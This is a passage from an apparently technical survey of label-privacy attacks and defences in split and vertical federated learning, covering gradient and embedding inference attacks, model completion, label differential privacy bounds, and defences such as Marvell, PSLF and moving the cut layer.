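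At ε = 1, the gradient-length and spectral attacks on Laplace noise score only 0.55 to 0.58, while the shortest-distance attack scores 0.70. Yang and colleagues warn that the weaker attacks give "a false sense of security". Even 0.70 understates what an attacker could do. A platform that knows the top part can recover the noisy label x and rank people by it, instead of turning it into a yes-or-no guess. This ranking has an AUC of 0.724 at ε = 1, almost the same as the 0.731 for flips, so most of the apparent privacy advantage of Laplace noise over flips comes from how the attack was scored.

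Yang and colleagues also compared how much accuracy the model loses with Laplace and Gaussian noise at a given level of attack success. They found similar curves and concluded that noise along the line between the two gradients is sufficient. The comparison may not test that conclusion. They describe adding the noise at the output of the network, where the derivative is a single number, so if they added the Gaussian noise there too, it could not have spread in any other direction. The results also differ more at the strongest setting on Criteo, where Laplace noise gave a test AUC of 0.710 and Gaussian noise 0.661 for nearly the same attack AUC.

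### Why flips did worse

At ε = 0.1, flips gave a test AUC 0.04 lower than Laplace noise did on Avazu and 0.11 lower on Criteo. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because flips, unlike Laplace noise, bias the gradients.

If bias were the whole problem, the shop could remove it with the correction for flipped labels. The corrected labels would then be less noisy than Laplace labels:

| ε | Variance of a corrected flip | Variance of Laplace noise |
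|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |

For every ε, the corrected flip has less than half the variance of the Laplace noise and, as in the comparison with ALIBI's vectors, carries at least as much information. The flips therefore contained enough information for the model to perform as well as it did with Laplace noise, but the training did not use it.

Bias alone should not reduce the AUC much either, because it leaves people in the same order.

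Slow learning is a more likely explanation for the gap between the two methods. At ε = 0.1, flips shrink the average difference between clickers' and non-clickers' labels to a twentieth of its true size. If the model makes one pass over the data at the same learning rate as with Laplace noise, it separates the two groups much more slowly and may still be far from its best when the data run out. At ε = 1 the difference shrinks only by about half, and at ε = 10 it hardly shrinks. The gap between the methods likewise falls from large at 0.1 to about 0.01 at 1 and practically zero at 10. Testing corrected flips would settle the matter, but Yang and colleagues did not do this. Until someone does, the table is weak evidence for preferring Laplace noise.

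### Marvell: noise without a privacy budget

Li and colleagues, who rejected differential privacy for split learning, had a similar idea earlier about the direction of the noise. They noticed that the gradients of buyers and non-buyers lie close to a single line. Their first defence, max_norm, adds Gaussian noise along each gradient's own direction, with enough noise that every gradient in the batch has the same expected squared length as the longest one. It has no settings to tune, but it sends the longest gradient unchanged. If Ann's gradient has length 0.9 and Ben's 0.1, Ben's gets noise with a standard deviation nearly nine times its length, while Ann's gets none. A platform that knew the top part would find an exact match for Ann's gradient. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attacks they have not considered may break the method.

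In Marvell, their main defence, the shop adds Gaussian noise of one shape to buyers' gradients and of another to non-buyers'. It optimises the two shapes to make the groups as hard to tell apart as possible within a limit on the average noise per person.

To measure how different the groups look, Marvell adds up two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions, and it is zero when they are identical. If the sum is at most κ, with κ below 4, then no method of scoring the gradients can have a leak AUC above

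½ + √κ/2 − κ/8.

The limit is 0.595 for κ = 0.04 and 0.875 for κ = 1. Li and colleagues write ε instead of κ, but their ε is not a privacy budget.

Finding the best noise shapes is normally hard, because each is a matrix with as many rows as the gradient has entries. Li and colleagues simplify the problem by treating each group's gradients as a round Gaussian cloud. The best noise then has one strength along the line between the two clouds' centres and another in all other directions, so the shop has to find only four numbers, two for each group. It sets the overall noise limit to s times the squared distance between the centres, which makes the noise shrink as the gradients do.

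On ISIC, a set of skin images for cancer prediction, the unprotected gradients had a leak AUC of about 1. Marvell with s = 4 reduced it to about 0.5 for attacks using either the gradient's length or its direction. Equal Gaussian noise in all directions was much less effective: even when its expected squared length was more than 20 times that of the longest gradient in the batch, the direction attack had an AUC above 0.9. The gradients had 1,600 entries, so at 20 times, the noise along any one line had a standard deviation of only 11% of the longest gradient's length. Most of the noise was in directions where it could not hide the label.

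Marvell's limit on the AUC applies to groups, so it does not protect each person as label DP does. Marvell sets the amount of noise using the average gap between the gradients of buyers and non-buyers. If the noise along the line has a standard deviation of twice that gap, the shortest-distance attack is right 60% of the time for someone whose two possible gradients are separated by the average gap, and 93% of the time for someone whose gradients are six times as far apart. GradPerturb avoids this by scaling the noise to each person's gap.

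Marvell has no ε for two further reasons. Its noise has a different shape for buyers and non-buyers, so the choice of noise depends on the labels. It also draws fresh noise in every pass, and Li and colleagues leave attacks that combine several passes as an open question.

### PSLF: a second top model that never affects the messages

All these methods hide labels from the platform but make the shop's own model worse. Because the shop knows the true labels, it can keep a better model for itself. *PSLF* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the shop two top models. The first is trained on flipped labels and produces the gradients that the shop sends. The second takes the same embeddings but is trained on the true labels, and the shop uses it to improve its predictions.

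The platform's messages satisfy label DP because they depend on the true labels only through the flipped ones. This guarantee holds only if the second model never influences the first. If the second model passed gradients back to the platform, or if the two models shared parameters, the true labels would affect the messages, as they would in TPSL with clean updates.

The flipping step is a version of randomised response that can use more classes than the original task. Wan and colleagues also repeat some records in training (upsampling) to protect against known attacks. The shop would have to choose those records by their flipped labels, since the platform sees which records enter each batch.

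*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) independently tests PSLF, reimplementing it for a client who fine-tunes a large language model on someone else's server. The server sees the texts but should not learn their labels. One task was SST-2, in which the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. "Leak" is the highest score any of three attacks reached during training. Guessing scores about 50. The PSLF rows use nine classes of flipped label.

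| Method | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa leak | Flan-T5 accuracy | Flan-T5 leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradients sent | 82.9 | 53.9 | 92.8 | 55.8 |
| PSLF, ε = 0 | 75.7 | 55.3 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| PSLF, ε = 0.1 | 85.0 | 64.9 | 92.9 | 70.1 |
| PSLF, ε = 0.2 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| PSLF, ε = 0.3 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| No protection | 96.9 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 98.3 |

At ε = 0 the flipped labels are completely random, so the server learns nothing from them. The accuracy of 75.7% must come from what the client learns privately from its true labels. The client does better (82.9%) if it sends no gradients and trains a small model on the output of the original network, because gradients from random labels only damage that network. At ε = 0.1, PSLF is two points more accurate than sending no gradients for DeBERTa, but barely more accurate for Flan-T5. The benefit is clear only at ε =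 0.2 and above.

The leak of 97% at ε = 0.2 is compatible with the guarantee if the client randomises each label only once. In that case, everything the client sends can multiply the odds on any one label by at most 1.22, so most of the score must reflect what the server can infer from the reviews themselves. A review's wording nearly determines whether it is positive, and the network learns to separate positive from negative reviews by training on thousands of noisy labels. Even at ε = 0 the leak is above 50%, partly because the texts contain some information about the labels and partly because the score is the highest of many measurements.

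Zmushko and colleagues call the differential privacy bounds loose and inconsistent with what they observe. A loose bound would allow more leakage than anyone measures, but here the measured attack score is higher than the bound seems to permit. The score also counts what the server can guess from the texts, which ε does not limit.

They also report that they could not find a stable configuration for PSLF. On QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, DeBERTa's accuracy with two classes of flipped label was 66.3% at ε = 0, 91.4% at 0.3 and 65.3% at 0.6. Less noise (a higher ε) should not reduce accuracy that much, so the training must have been unreliable. This result comes from one reimplementation on large language models, which are very different from the advertising models for which most of these defences were designed.

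P³EFT reached 96.5% accuracy with a leak of 62.6 for DeBERTa on SST-2. The server's training step is linear in the gradient it receives, so the client can add a large random vector to the gradient it sends to one server, subtract the same vector from the gradient it sends to another, and average the two results to get the correct update. The client also trains the network so that its outputs do not separate the labels. P³EFT has no ε, and the two-server method does not work for the platform and the shop, because the platform keeps and updates its own part of the model and so has to see the correct total.

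PSLF's guarantee covers what the shop sends during training, but not the second model, whose predictions depend directly on the true labels. If that model has partly memorised its training data, it might give Ann a 90% chance of buying if she bought and a 30% chance if she did not. A platform that sees the prediction can then make a good guess at her label, and PSLF's ε does not limit how accurate that guess can be. In advertising, it may be hard to keep the predictions from the platform, because a shop that bids more for likelier buyers reveals them through its bids.

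The shop could release only the first model's predictions, which are post-processing of the flipped labels and cause no further privacy loss. Or it could train the second model with differential privacy, using a separate budget, and the total privacy budget would be the sum of the two. The second budget would improve accuracy more than the first, because nobody outside the shop needs the second model's gradients and the shop can sum them over a whole batch and add noise only to the total.

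## What the guarantee bounds about label inference

A model trained on randomised labels can still predict the true ones. Anyone who has the model and the features of the people in the training set can therefore use its predictions to guess their labels. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) concluded that the guarantee is much weaker than it appears, because an attacker can "un-noise" the labels.

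Wu and colleagues call this the simple prediction attack. They ran it on models trained with several label-private methods on CIFAR-10, where a random guess is right 10% of the time:

| Method | ε | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy of the attack on training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-FM | 1 | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| RRWithPrior, prior from outside data | 0.1 | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Plain randomised response | 0.1 | 15.5% | 15.8% |
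| ALIBI | 0.1 | 13.6% | 13.9% |

At ε = 0.1, the training output can raise the odds on any one label by at most 11%. Yet the attack succeeded for 86.9% of the images with one method and for about 15% with two others, so ε does not determine the attack's accuracy. The model was about as accurate on test images, whose labels it had never used, as on training images. The attack therefore worked because the labels can be predicted from the images, not because the model had memorised them.

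In split learning, neither party holds the whole model, but the platform can try something similar with the embeddings from its own part.

### No ε caps the accuracy of an attack

Wu and colleagues proved that for any ε above zero, there are data on which an attack's accuracy is arbitrarily close to 100%, so a shop cannot choose an ε small enough to guarantee that every attack stays below, say, 90%.

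If the features completely determine the label, an attacker who already knows how labels depend on features infers every label correctly without looking at the output, even at ε = 0.

For an attacker without that knowledge, the proof uses data with only two kinds of people. Suppose a shop's customers each own one of two types of phone, and the shop sells a case that was bought by everyone with the type it fits and nobody else. The shop applies randomised response to the labels and trains a model that predicts, for each type of phone, the noisy label more common among its owners.

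At ε = 0.1, each noisy label is right 52.5% of the time, so it reveals little on its own, but the noise averages out over a large group. With 100 customers per phone, the majority label is right about 69% of the time. With 10,000, it is wrong less than once in a million tries, and the attacker then knows every customer's label. Halving ε doesn't prevent the attack, but it roughly quadruples the number of customers needed.

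### The gain over a guess from features

Wu and colleagues therefore measure an attack by its advantage. The baseline is the accuracy of someone who knows the features and how labels depend on them, and who guesses each person's likeliest label. The advantage is the attack's accuracy minus this baseline. Under (ε, δ)-label DP, it is at most

1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which the shop replaces Ann's label with "no purchase" and changes nothing else. In the imaginary run, the attacker's guess about Ann cannot depend on her true label, so on average it is right no more often than the best guess from her features. It remains to limit how far the guess can change between the two runs. Let p be the probability of a particular guess in the real run and q its probability in the imaginary one. Label DP gives one inequality for making that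 guess and another for not making it:

p ≤ e^ε q + δ
1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p) + δ.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is the bound written differently. Averaging over Ann's possible labels, and then over everyone in the data, completes the proof.

For yes-no labels with δ = 0, the largest possible advantage is half this bound. Baseline accuracy for such labels is at least 50%, and an attacker gains most about people whose features make both labels equally likely. At ε = 1, the attacker's accuracy for these people can rise from 50% to 73.1%, a gain of 23.1 percentage points, compared with the bound of 46.2.

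Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived a limit that takes the baseline b into account. With δ = 0, an attack's success is at most the smaller of

e^ε b and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − b).

In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved the same kind of limit for a family of guarantees that includes label DP. The gap between this limit and the baseline b is largest when b = 1/(1 + e^ε), where it equals Wu and colleagues' bound. At ε = 1, this value of b is 26.9%, which is impossible with two labels. If 97% of people do not buy, b is at least 97%, and the gain over b at ε = 1 is at most 1.9 points.

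Even this limit can be pessimistic, because it uses only ε, not the shape of the noise. For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6, the standard formula allows a gain of more than 99 points. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the noise and found a worst-case gain of 52 points.

### The limit on the odds

Label DP also limits how much the transcript can change the platform's belief about whether Ann bought. By Bayes' rule, the platform's odds that she bought, after it sees the transcript, equal its earlier odds times the ratio of the transcript's probability if she bought to its probability if she did not. With δ = 0, label DP keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the logarithm of the odds changes by at most ε in either direction. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) call this change the multiplicative advantage in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label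 Inference Attacks*.

Suppose Ann clicked on an advertisement for running shoes, and her browsing history suggests a 3% chance that she bought them. The odds that she did are 3 to 97. At ε = 1, the transcript can raise those odds to at most 8.2 to 97, a probability of 7.8%, or lower them to at least 1.1 to 97, a probability of 1.1%.

| ε | Bound on the advantage (points) | Largest advantage for yes-no labels (points) | Factor on the odds | Highest chance for Ann, from 3% |
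|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 46.2 | 23.1 | 2.7 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 76.2 | 38.1 | 7.4 | 18.6% |
| 4 | 96.4 | 48.2 | 54.6 | 62.8% |
| 8 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 2,981 | 98.9% |

At ε = 1, the attack has no advantage at all for Ann, because even at 7.8% the best guess is still "no purchase". Busa-Fekete and colleagues worked out the exact advantage under randomised response. If the flip probability is q = 1/(1 + e^ε) and a person's features give a chance r of buying, the advantage is

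min(r, 1 − r) − q

when r lies between q and 1 − q, and zero otherwise. At ε = 1, an attacker gains accuracy only for people whose chance of buying is between 26.9% and 73.1%. Few people in advertising data are in that range. On one of their datasets, the average advantage at ε = 1 was 0.00095, less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The platform can learn something about the labels even when its advantage is zero. Suppose its features are useless, 3% of people buy, and it reads labels that the shop randomised at ε = 1. Its best guess for everyone is still "no purchase", so its advantage is zero. But ranking people by their noisy labels gives it an AUC of 0.73. A platform that wants to find likely buyers cares about the ranking, so for rare labels the limit on the odds is more informative than the limit on accuracy.

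A common alternative to label DP, used in some advertising systems, is to publish only the share of buyers in random groups of people. This doesn't limit how much the odds on a person's label can change. If 3% of people buy, 78% of groups of eight contain no buyer, and a published share of zero reveals all eight labels with certainty. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues chose settings that gave similar model accuracy, groups and randomised response had similar average advantages. But the groups revealed some people's labels with certainty, which randomised response never did because it changes anyone's odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

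### When the assumptions fail

**Correlated labels.** The bound on the advantage assumes that one person's label is independent of everyone else's. Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide whether to buy a product for all 100 of its employees. The shop randomises their labels separately at ε = 0.5, so each noisy label is correct 62.2% of the time. The majority of the 100 noisy labels is correct more than 99% of the time, which is about 49 points above the coin-toss baseline, while the bound for independent labels is 24.5 points. The proof fails at the imaginary run because replacing one employee's label does not hide it when the other 99 still reveal it.

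The shop could treat the whole company as one entry, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as such groups grow. An alternative is Pufferfish privacy, in which the designer specifies the secrets and the correlations an attacker might know about, and limits how much the odds on each secret can change. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that some algorithms that satisfy this definition leak nothing when run once but reveal the entire dataset when run more than once. This is a serious weakness for systems that send many messages. The paper also proves that the extra conditions needed to prevent such leaks are inequalities like those of differential privacy.

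**Unknown features.** The baseline also assumes that the attacker has the features, which an outsider who obtains the finished model may lack. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues put the baseline at more than 80% for an attacker with the images and 10% for one without them. Label DP does not stop a model from revealing its training images, so an outsider who recovered them could go from 10% to more than 80% without any breach of the guarantee. Full differential privacy also protects the images, and at ε = 0.1 it limits this outsider to 15%.

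Full differential privacy would not protect the shop's labels from the platform with a tighter bound than label DP gives at the same ε, because the platform already has its own features. It would help only by protecting features that the shop adds, which label DP leaves unprotected.

Nobody knows exactly how real labels depend on features, so researchers must estimate the baseline. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on unprotected labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They caution that such estimates fail when the attacker has significant side information or when several mechanisms use the same data. Auditors can avoid the problem by planting random yes-no labels, for which the baseline is exactly 50%.

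The choice of baseline can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a shop sells 100 equally popular products and wants to hide which one each customer bought. If the platform knows nothing about the customers, Kulynych and colleagues' formula at ε = 1 limits the platform's success at guessing the product to 2.7%, a gain of 1.7 points. If the platform can already identify the right product from its features 30% of the time, the limit is 74%, a gain of 44 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn that assuming an attacker who knows too little understates the risk.

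### How close attacks come to the bound

Wu and colleagues first tested their bound on simulated data, where they could calculate the baseline exactly. They drew 100 people with 100 features each, from either two or 100 classes, and trained a logistic regression on randomised labels, repeating this for 1,000 draws of the labels. The simple prediction attack never exceeded the bound. With 100 classes, it came close at ε = 10, where the model had in effect memorised labels that the features alone could not predict. It also came close at ε = 0.1, but this is a weak test because the bound there is only five points. With two classes, the bound was often far too high, as expected when the true maximum is half as large.

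They then used a million records from a Criteo dataset in which about 3% of advertisements led to a click. An attacker who always guessed "no click" would score 97%, so they weighted the results to make clicks and non-clicks each count for half, which gives any constant guess a score of 50%. Their baseline was 67.6%, the best test score of any model they had trained. A better model may exist, in which case the true baseline is higher and the attack's advantage is smaller.

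The attack scored only slightly above 67.6% at ε = 8, where the bound allows a gain of 99.9 points. At ε = 2 and below it scored below the baseline, though the private models at those settings also predicted clicks worse than a constant prediction did. Wu and colleagues suspected that the gap between the bound and the attack's results was partly due to a weak attack.

That suspicion is correct for a platform in split learning. The simple prediction attack uses only the finished model, while the platform may also be able to read each person's noisy label from the gradients. Under plain randomised response at ε = 2, those labels are right 88.1% of the time for both clicks and non-clicks, so they would score 88.1% on the weighted measure, at least 20 points above the estimated baseline. The Criteo result is therefore not evidence that ε = 2, let alone ε = 8, is safe against a party that sees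 the transcript.

### Is a correct guess a privacy violation?

Researchers disagree about whether inference from features violates privacy. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues found that they could predict the race of North Carolina voters from names and addresses as accurately with differentially private census data as with older census data. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten specialists, including Cynthia Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that calling it a violation to infer a smoker's cancer risk from studies of other people is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They also pointed out that the prediction depends on the inputs and not the person, so the predicted race may change if someone moves house.

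*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly objects to measuring privacy by comparing what people know before and after a release. By that measure, every general finding counts as a leak. Wu and colleagues also argue that label leakage in absolute terms should not count as a privacy violation.

*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* takes the opposite view. It relates the privacy loss to the Jeffreys divergence between the features of people with positive labels and those of people with negative labels. This divergence is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, the same quantity that Marvell limits for gradients. A classifier needs the two groups' features to differ, so the paper concludes that label DP gives strong protection exactly where no good classifier exists.

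Busa-Fekete, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Label differential privacy and private training data release*, developed the argument for a company that publishes its training data. They treat features as evidence about the label instead of as something the attacker already has. Suppose 3% of customers made a purchase, and buyers were 500 times as likely as non-buyers to visit a delivery-tracking page. If a customer's published record shows such a visit, the probability that they made a purchase rises from 3% to 94%, even if the noisy label in the record is completely random. Adding noise only to the label can therefore leave the overall guarantee arbitrarily weak. The paper's solution is to replace some records with realistic synthetic ones.

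In vertical federated learning, the platform already has the features before training, so the shop does not expose anyone by releasing them. But the shop helps the platform learn how features relate to purchases. In Wu and colleagues' baseline, the attacker already knows this relationship, although a platform that has never seen sales data may not. Before training, the platform might know only that 3% of customers buy. Afterwards, the model might give Ann a 60% chance of buying. If the model would have given her 60% even without her label, the advantage includes none of that increase.

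If the label is an illness or a pregnancy, Ann may risk more from a model trained on other customers than from the use of her own label. Lowering ε reduces that risk only by making the model worse, so the shop has to deal with it in other ways, such as restricting who can get predictions or not training the model.

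## Leakage through embeddings and trained models, and how it is audited

The platform can guess labels from its own embeddings, without analysing gradients. Training adjusts its bottom part so that the embeddings of likely buyers move away from everyone else's, because this helps the shop's top part separate the two groups. The platform computes the embeddings itself, so the shop cannot withhold them or add noise to them.

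### Clustering the embeddings

The spectral attack works on embeddings as well as gradients. In *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) score each user in a batch by |⟨z − μ, v⟩|, where z is the user's embedding, μ is the batch average and v is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. The platform then splits the users into two clusters by score and labels the smaller cluster as buyers.

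Suppose μ is (1, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Ann's embedding, (4, 5), gives a score of 5, and Ben's, (0.5, 0), gives 1.1. When buyers are rare, the average embedding μ lies close to the non-buyers' embeddings, so a high score suggests a buyer.

When 3% of users are buyers, the theorem behind the method guarantees a clean separation only if the two groups' centres are at least 14 standard deviations apart. Real buyers and non-buyers are much closer together than that, so in practice the scores give only a rough ranking.

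Sun and colleagues tested the attack on 45 million Criteo click records, with five layers on the platform's side and three on the shop's. Without protection, the attack's AUC was about 0.78. When the shop trained on labels randomised at ε = 0.5, the AUC was still close to 0.75, and Marvell's gradient noise had no greater effect. On a version of the data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, Sun and colleagues labelled the higher-scoring cluster as positive and reached an AUC of 0.782. Nothing in the method explains why positives should score higher, so this shortcut may fail on other data.

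### Why the Criteo result does not breach label DP

Label DP's limit on the odds still applies to embeddings, because the platform computes them from its features and the shop's messages, which makes them post-processing of private outputs. Sun and colleagues concluded that label DP fails to prevent leakage from embeddings. That is true if leakage means any ability to guess labels, but it does not contradict the guarantee.

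Most of the attack's success must come from people's features and what the model learned about those features from millions of other records, rather than from people's own labels. At ε = 0.5, ranking people by their noisy labels gives an AUC of only 0.62, while the attack on the embeddings, which also reflect this other information, gave 0.75.

As Sun and colleagues varied ε and the strength of Marvell's noise, the attack's AUC never exceeded the model's AUC on test data. Training did not use the test labels, so this result is no evidence that the embeddings had memorised individual labels. Sun and colleagues did not report a more direct check, such as running the same attack on people left out of training to see whether it did worse.

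The ceiling applies only to the spectral attack. They explain it by saying that embeddings can predict labels no better than the whole model does. But the shop had no features of its own in these tests, so its top part worked from the embeddings alone. A platform with a good enough copy of the top part could therefore make the same predictions as the whole model.

The practical concern is that joint training lets the platform rank users almost as well as the shop's model can. Randomising the labels at ε = 0.5 hardly reduces this ability.

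### Reducing the correlation between embeddings and labels

Sun and colleagues' defence gives the shop's training a second goal of making the embeddings less dependent on the labels. They measure this dependence by distance correlation, which here captures how strongly the distance between two users' embeddings is related to whether their labels differ.

For each pair of users j and k in a batch of n, the shop computes the distance between their embeddings, s_jk, and the distance between their labels, t_jk, which is 0 or 1. It then subtracts the row and column averages from each table of distances and adds back the overall average, which gives A_jk and B_jk. The distance covariance is

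dCov²(z, y) = (1/n²) Σ_jk A_jk B_jk,

and the distance correlation is

dCor(z, y) = dCov²(z, y) / √(dCov²(z, z) · dCov²(y, y)).

Suppose four users have the one-number embeddings 0, 0, 1 and 1. The distance correlation is 1 if the last two users are the buyers, and 0 if the second and fourth are. The shop trains on the usual loss plus α · log dCor(z, y), where a larger α favours privacy over accuracy. The calculation covers every pair of users, so each table has 67 million entries for a batch of 8,192.

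With α between 0.002 and 0.005, the spectral attack's AUC on Criteo fell to about 0.5, while the model's test AUC stayed close to 0.78. On Avazu, α = 0.03 reduced the attack's AUC from 0.726 to 0.509 and the model's only from 0.753 to 0.750. Larger values of α lower the model's test AUC on Criteo, especially if the shop's part of the model is small. At α = 0.04, the test AUC was 0.715 with three layers on the shop's side and 0.585 with one.

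The defence hides the labels from this attack, but the embeddings still contain information about them. The shop's model reached 0.78 using these embeddings, which would have been impossible if they were independent of the labels. The shop's extra layers recover a pattern that the spectral attack misses. A platform that trained similar layers might recover it too, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

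The added loss has no privacy guarantee of its own. Its gradient depends on the labels in the batch, and the shop sends that gradient to the platform. If the shop computes the added loss from true labels, its messages no longer satisfy label DP, even if it randomises the labels for the main loss. Computing both losses from the same noisy labels avoids this problem.

### Completing the model with a few known labels

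A platform that knows a few people's labels can train its own replacement for the shop's top part. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this model completion. After joint training ends, the platform keeps its bottom part, adds new layers on top and trains the combined model on both its labelled examples and its unlabelled records. It does this with MixMatch, a method that trains the model partly on its own predictions.

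The attack usually needs only a few dozen labels. Fu and colleagues used 40 in an experiment with 50,000 training records, and they suggest that a company could buy that many from its employees. On a set of medical images, 70 labels gave an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of true cases the attack finds with the share of its reported cases that are real. The completed model can predict labels for anyone whose features the platform holds, including people outside the training data.

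The platform can carry out the attack while following the protocol. A malicious platform can strengthen the attack by enlarging the updates to its own part of the model, so that the joint model relies on that part more than on the other parties' parts. Fu and colleagues report that none of four defences, including noisy and compressed gradients, was effective against either version.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, measured the attack more carefully. From the attack's score, they subtracted the score of a model that the platform could train on its few labels alone, without joining the federated training. The table gives the difference for several kinds of gradient noise, at the strength they judged the best compromise between privacy and utility. NUS-WIDE is a set of web images, here with two classes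 of unequal size.

| Data | Noise on gradients | Attack's gain (points) | Cost to the joint model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 42.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.3 | 25.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | None | 24.3 | – |
| NUS-WIDE | Laplace | 18.8 | 1.5 |
| NUS-WIDE | Gaussian | 17.7 | 2.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | Marvell | 21.3 | 1.5 |

In these tests, the label party had no features. When it had its own features and bottom part, Laplace noise cut the gain on CIFAR-10 from 31.0 points to 1.2 and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Kang and colleagues advise against giving the label party only a top part. The gain was generally largest with 40 or 80 labels, because a platform with more labels can already train a fairly good model alone.

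Neither paper tested model completion against randomised labels. Kang and colleagues set the noise strength directly and state no ε, so their results do not show how well the attack works at a given level of label DP. Label DP does not limit how well the bottom part predicts labels in general, so the attack should weaken only about as much as the joint model does, as the spectral attack did on Criteo.

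Kang and colleagues also use a different baseline from the bound on the advantage. The bound assumes that the attacker already knows how labels depend on features, whereas they count everything the platform learns from joint training as leakage. They scored the attack on the records for which the finished model makes predictions. If none of those records were in the training data, the whole gain of 42.8 points came from general patterns, not from the labels of the people in those records.

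### How much label information the embeddings hold

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* disputes both attacks' assumption that a well-trained bottom part maps features to labels. The paper estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top part was 13 to 307 times the highest in the bottom part. The gap widened as the features were split among more parties. The paper concludes that bottom parts mainly extract features and that the top part learns the labels.

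These estimates more plausibly reflect how easily the labels can be read from each layer than how much information about them the layer contains. With one feature party, the top part computes everything from the embeddings, so its layers cannot contain more information about the labels than the embeddings do. The paper's proof that information grows with depth assumes that, once a layer's output is known, the features add no information about the label. Under that assumption, every layer of a two-party model contains the same information about the label. With several feature parties, the information can increase at the cut layer because the top part combines their embeddings.

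The paper's second test keeps the images but changes the labels. For example, the model learns whether a handwritten digit is odd or even instead of which digit it is. An attack that works only because the images naturally fall into ten groups matching the ten labels should do worse on the new task. The reported accuracy of model completion on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, and that of a clustering attack from 85.5% to 17.0%. The joint model remained about as accurate as before.

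Most of that fall comes from how the paper scales its results. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so the paper divides accuracy on the new task by the new chance level and multiplies by the old one. For odd and even digits, chance rises from 10% to 50%, so accuracy is divided by five and a perfect attack would score 20%. The reported scores of 18.7% and 17.0% correspond to actual accuracies of 93% and 85%. Digit shapes do not naturally divide into odd and even, so training had probably moved the embeddings towards the new labels.

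A similar correction applies to CIFAR-10, where one new task merges the ten classes into five, such as aeroplanes and ships into "transport". Model completion's reported accuracy fell from 29.6% on the original task to 23.5% on the new one, but the second figure corresponds to 47% of labels correct, with chance at 20%. The attack closed 22% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy on the original task and 34% on the new one.

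SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, provides better evidence that the clustering attack can fail. The attack scored 20.5% on the original task and slightly below the 10% chance level on two of the new ones, although the joint model was still about 90% accurate. The labels must have been recoverable from the embeddings, but not by looking for natural clusters. An attacker who can only cluster therefore depends heavily on natural alignment between features and labels, more than an attacker with some labelled examples does.

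### Moving the cut layer

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* also proposes a simple defence: giving the label party more of the network. The embeddings then come from an earlier layer, from which the labels are harder to infer. The table compares attack accuracy when the network is split at the second-to-last layer and three layers earlier. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Data | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Completion, late cut | Completion, early cut |
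|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. The early cut brought only the clustering attack on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, nearly to the level of random guessing, although the paper claims this result for some datasets more generally. Model completion still labelled almost two thirds of the house numbers correctly, and moving the cut earlier barely helped on MNIST. An earlier cut also reduced attack accuracy when combined with each of five other defences, which included differentially private noise but not randomised labels.

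Moving the cut to an earlier layer shifts some of the risk to the platform. Embeddings from there retain more of the raw features, so the shop can reconstruct the platform's data more easily. The paper therefore advises against moving the cut too far. The defence also cannot stop the platform from training a model on its raw features and the few labels it knows, even if the platform's part of the split model does almost nothing.

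If the shop randomises its labels before training, the privacy guarantee ε is the same wherever the network is divided.

### Audits with informed and uninformed attackers

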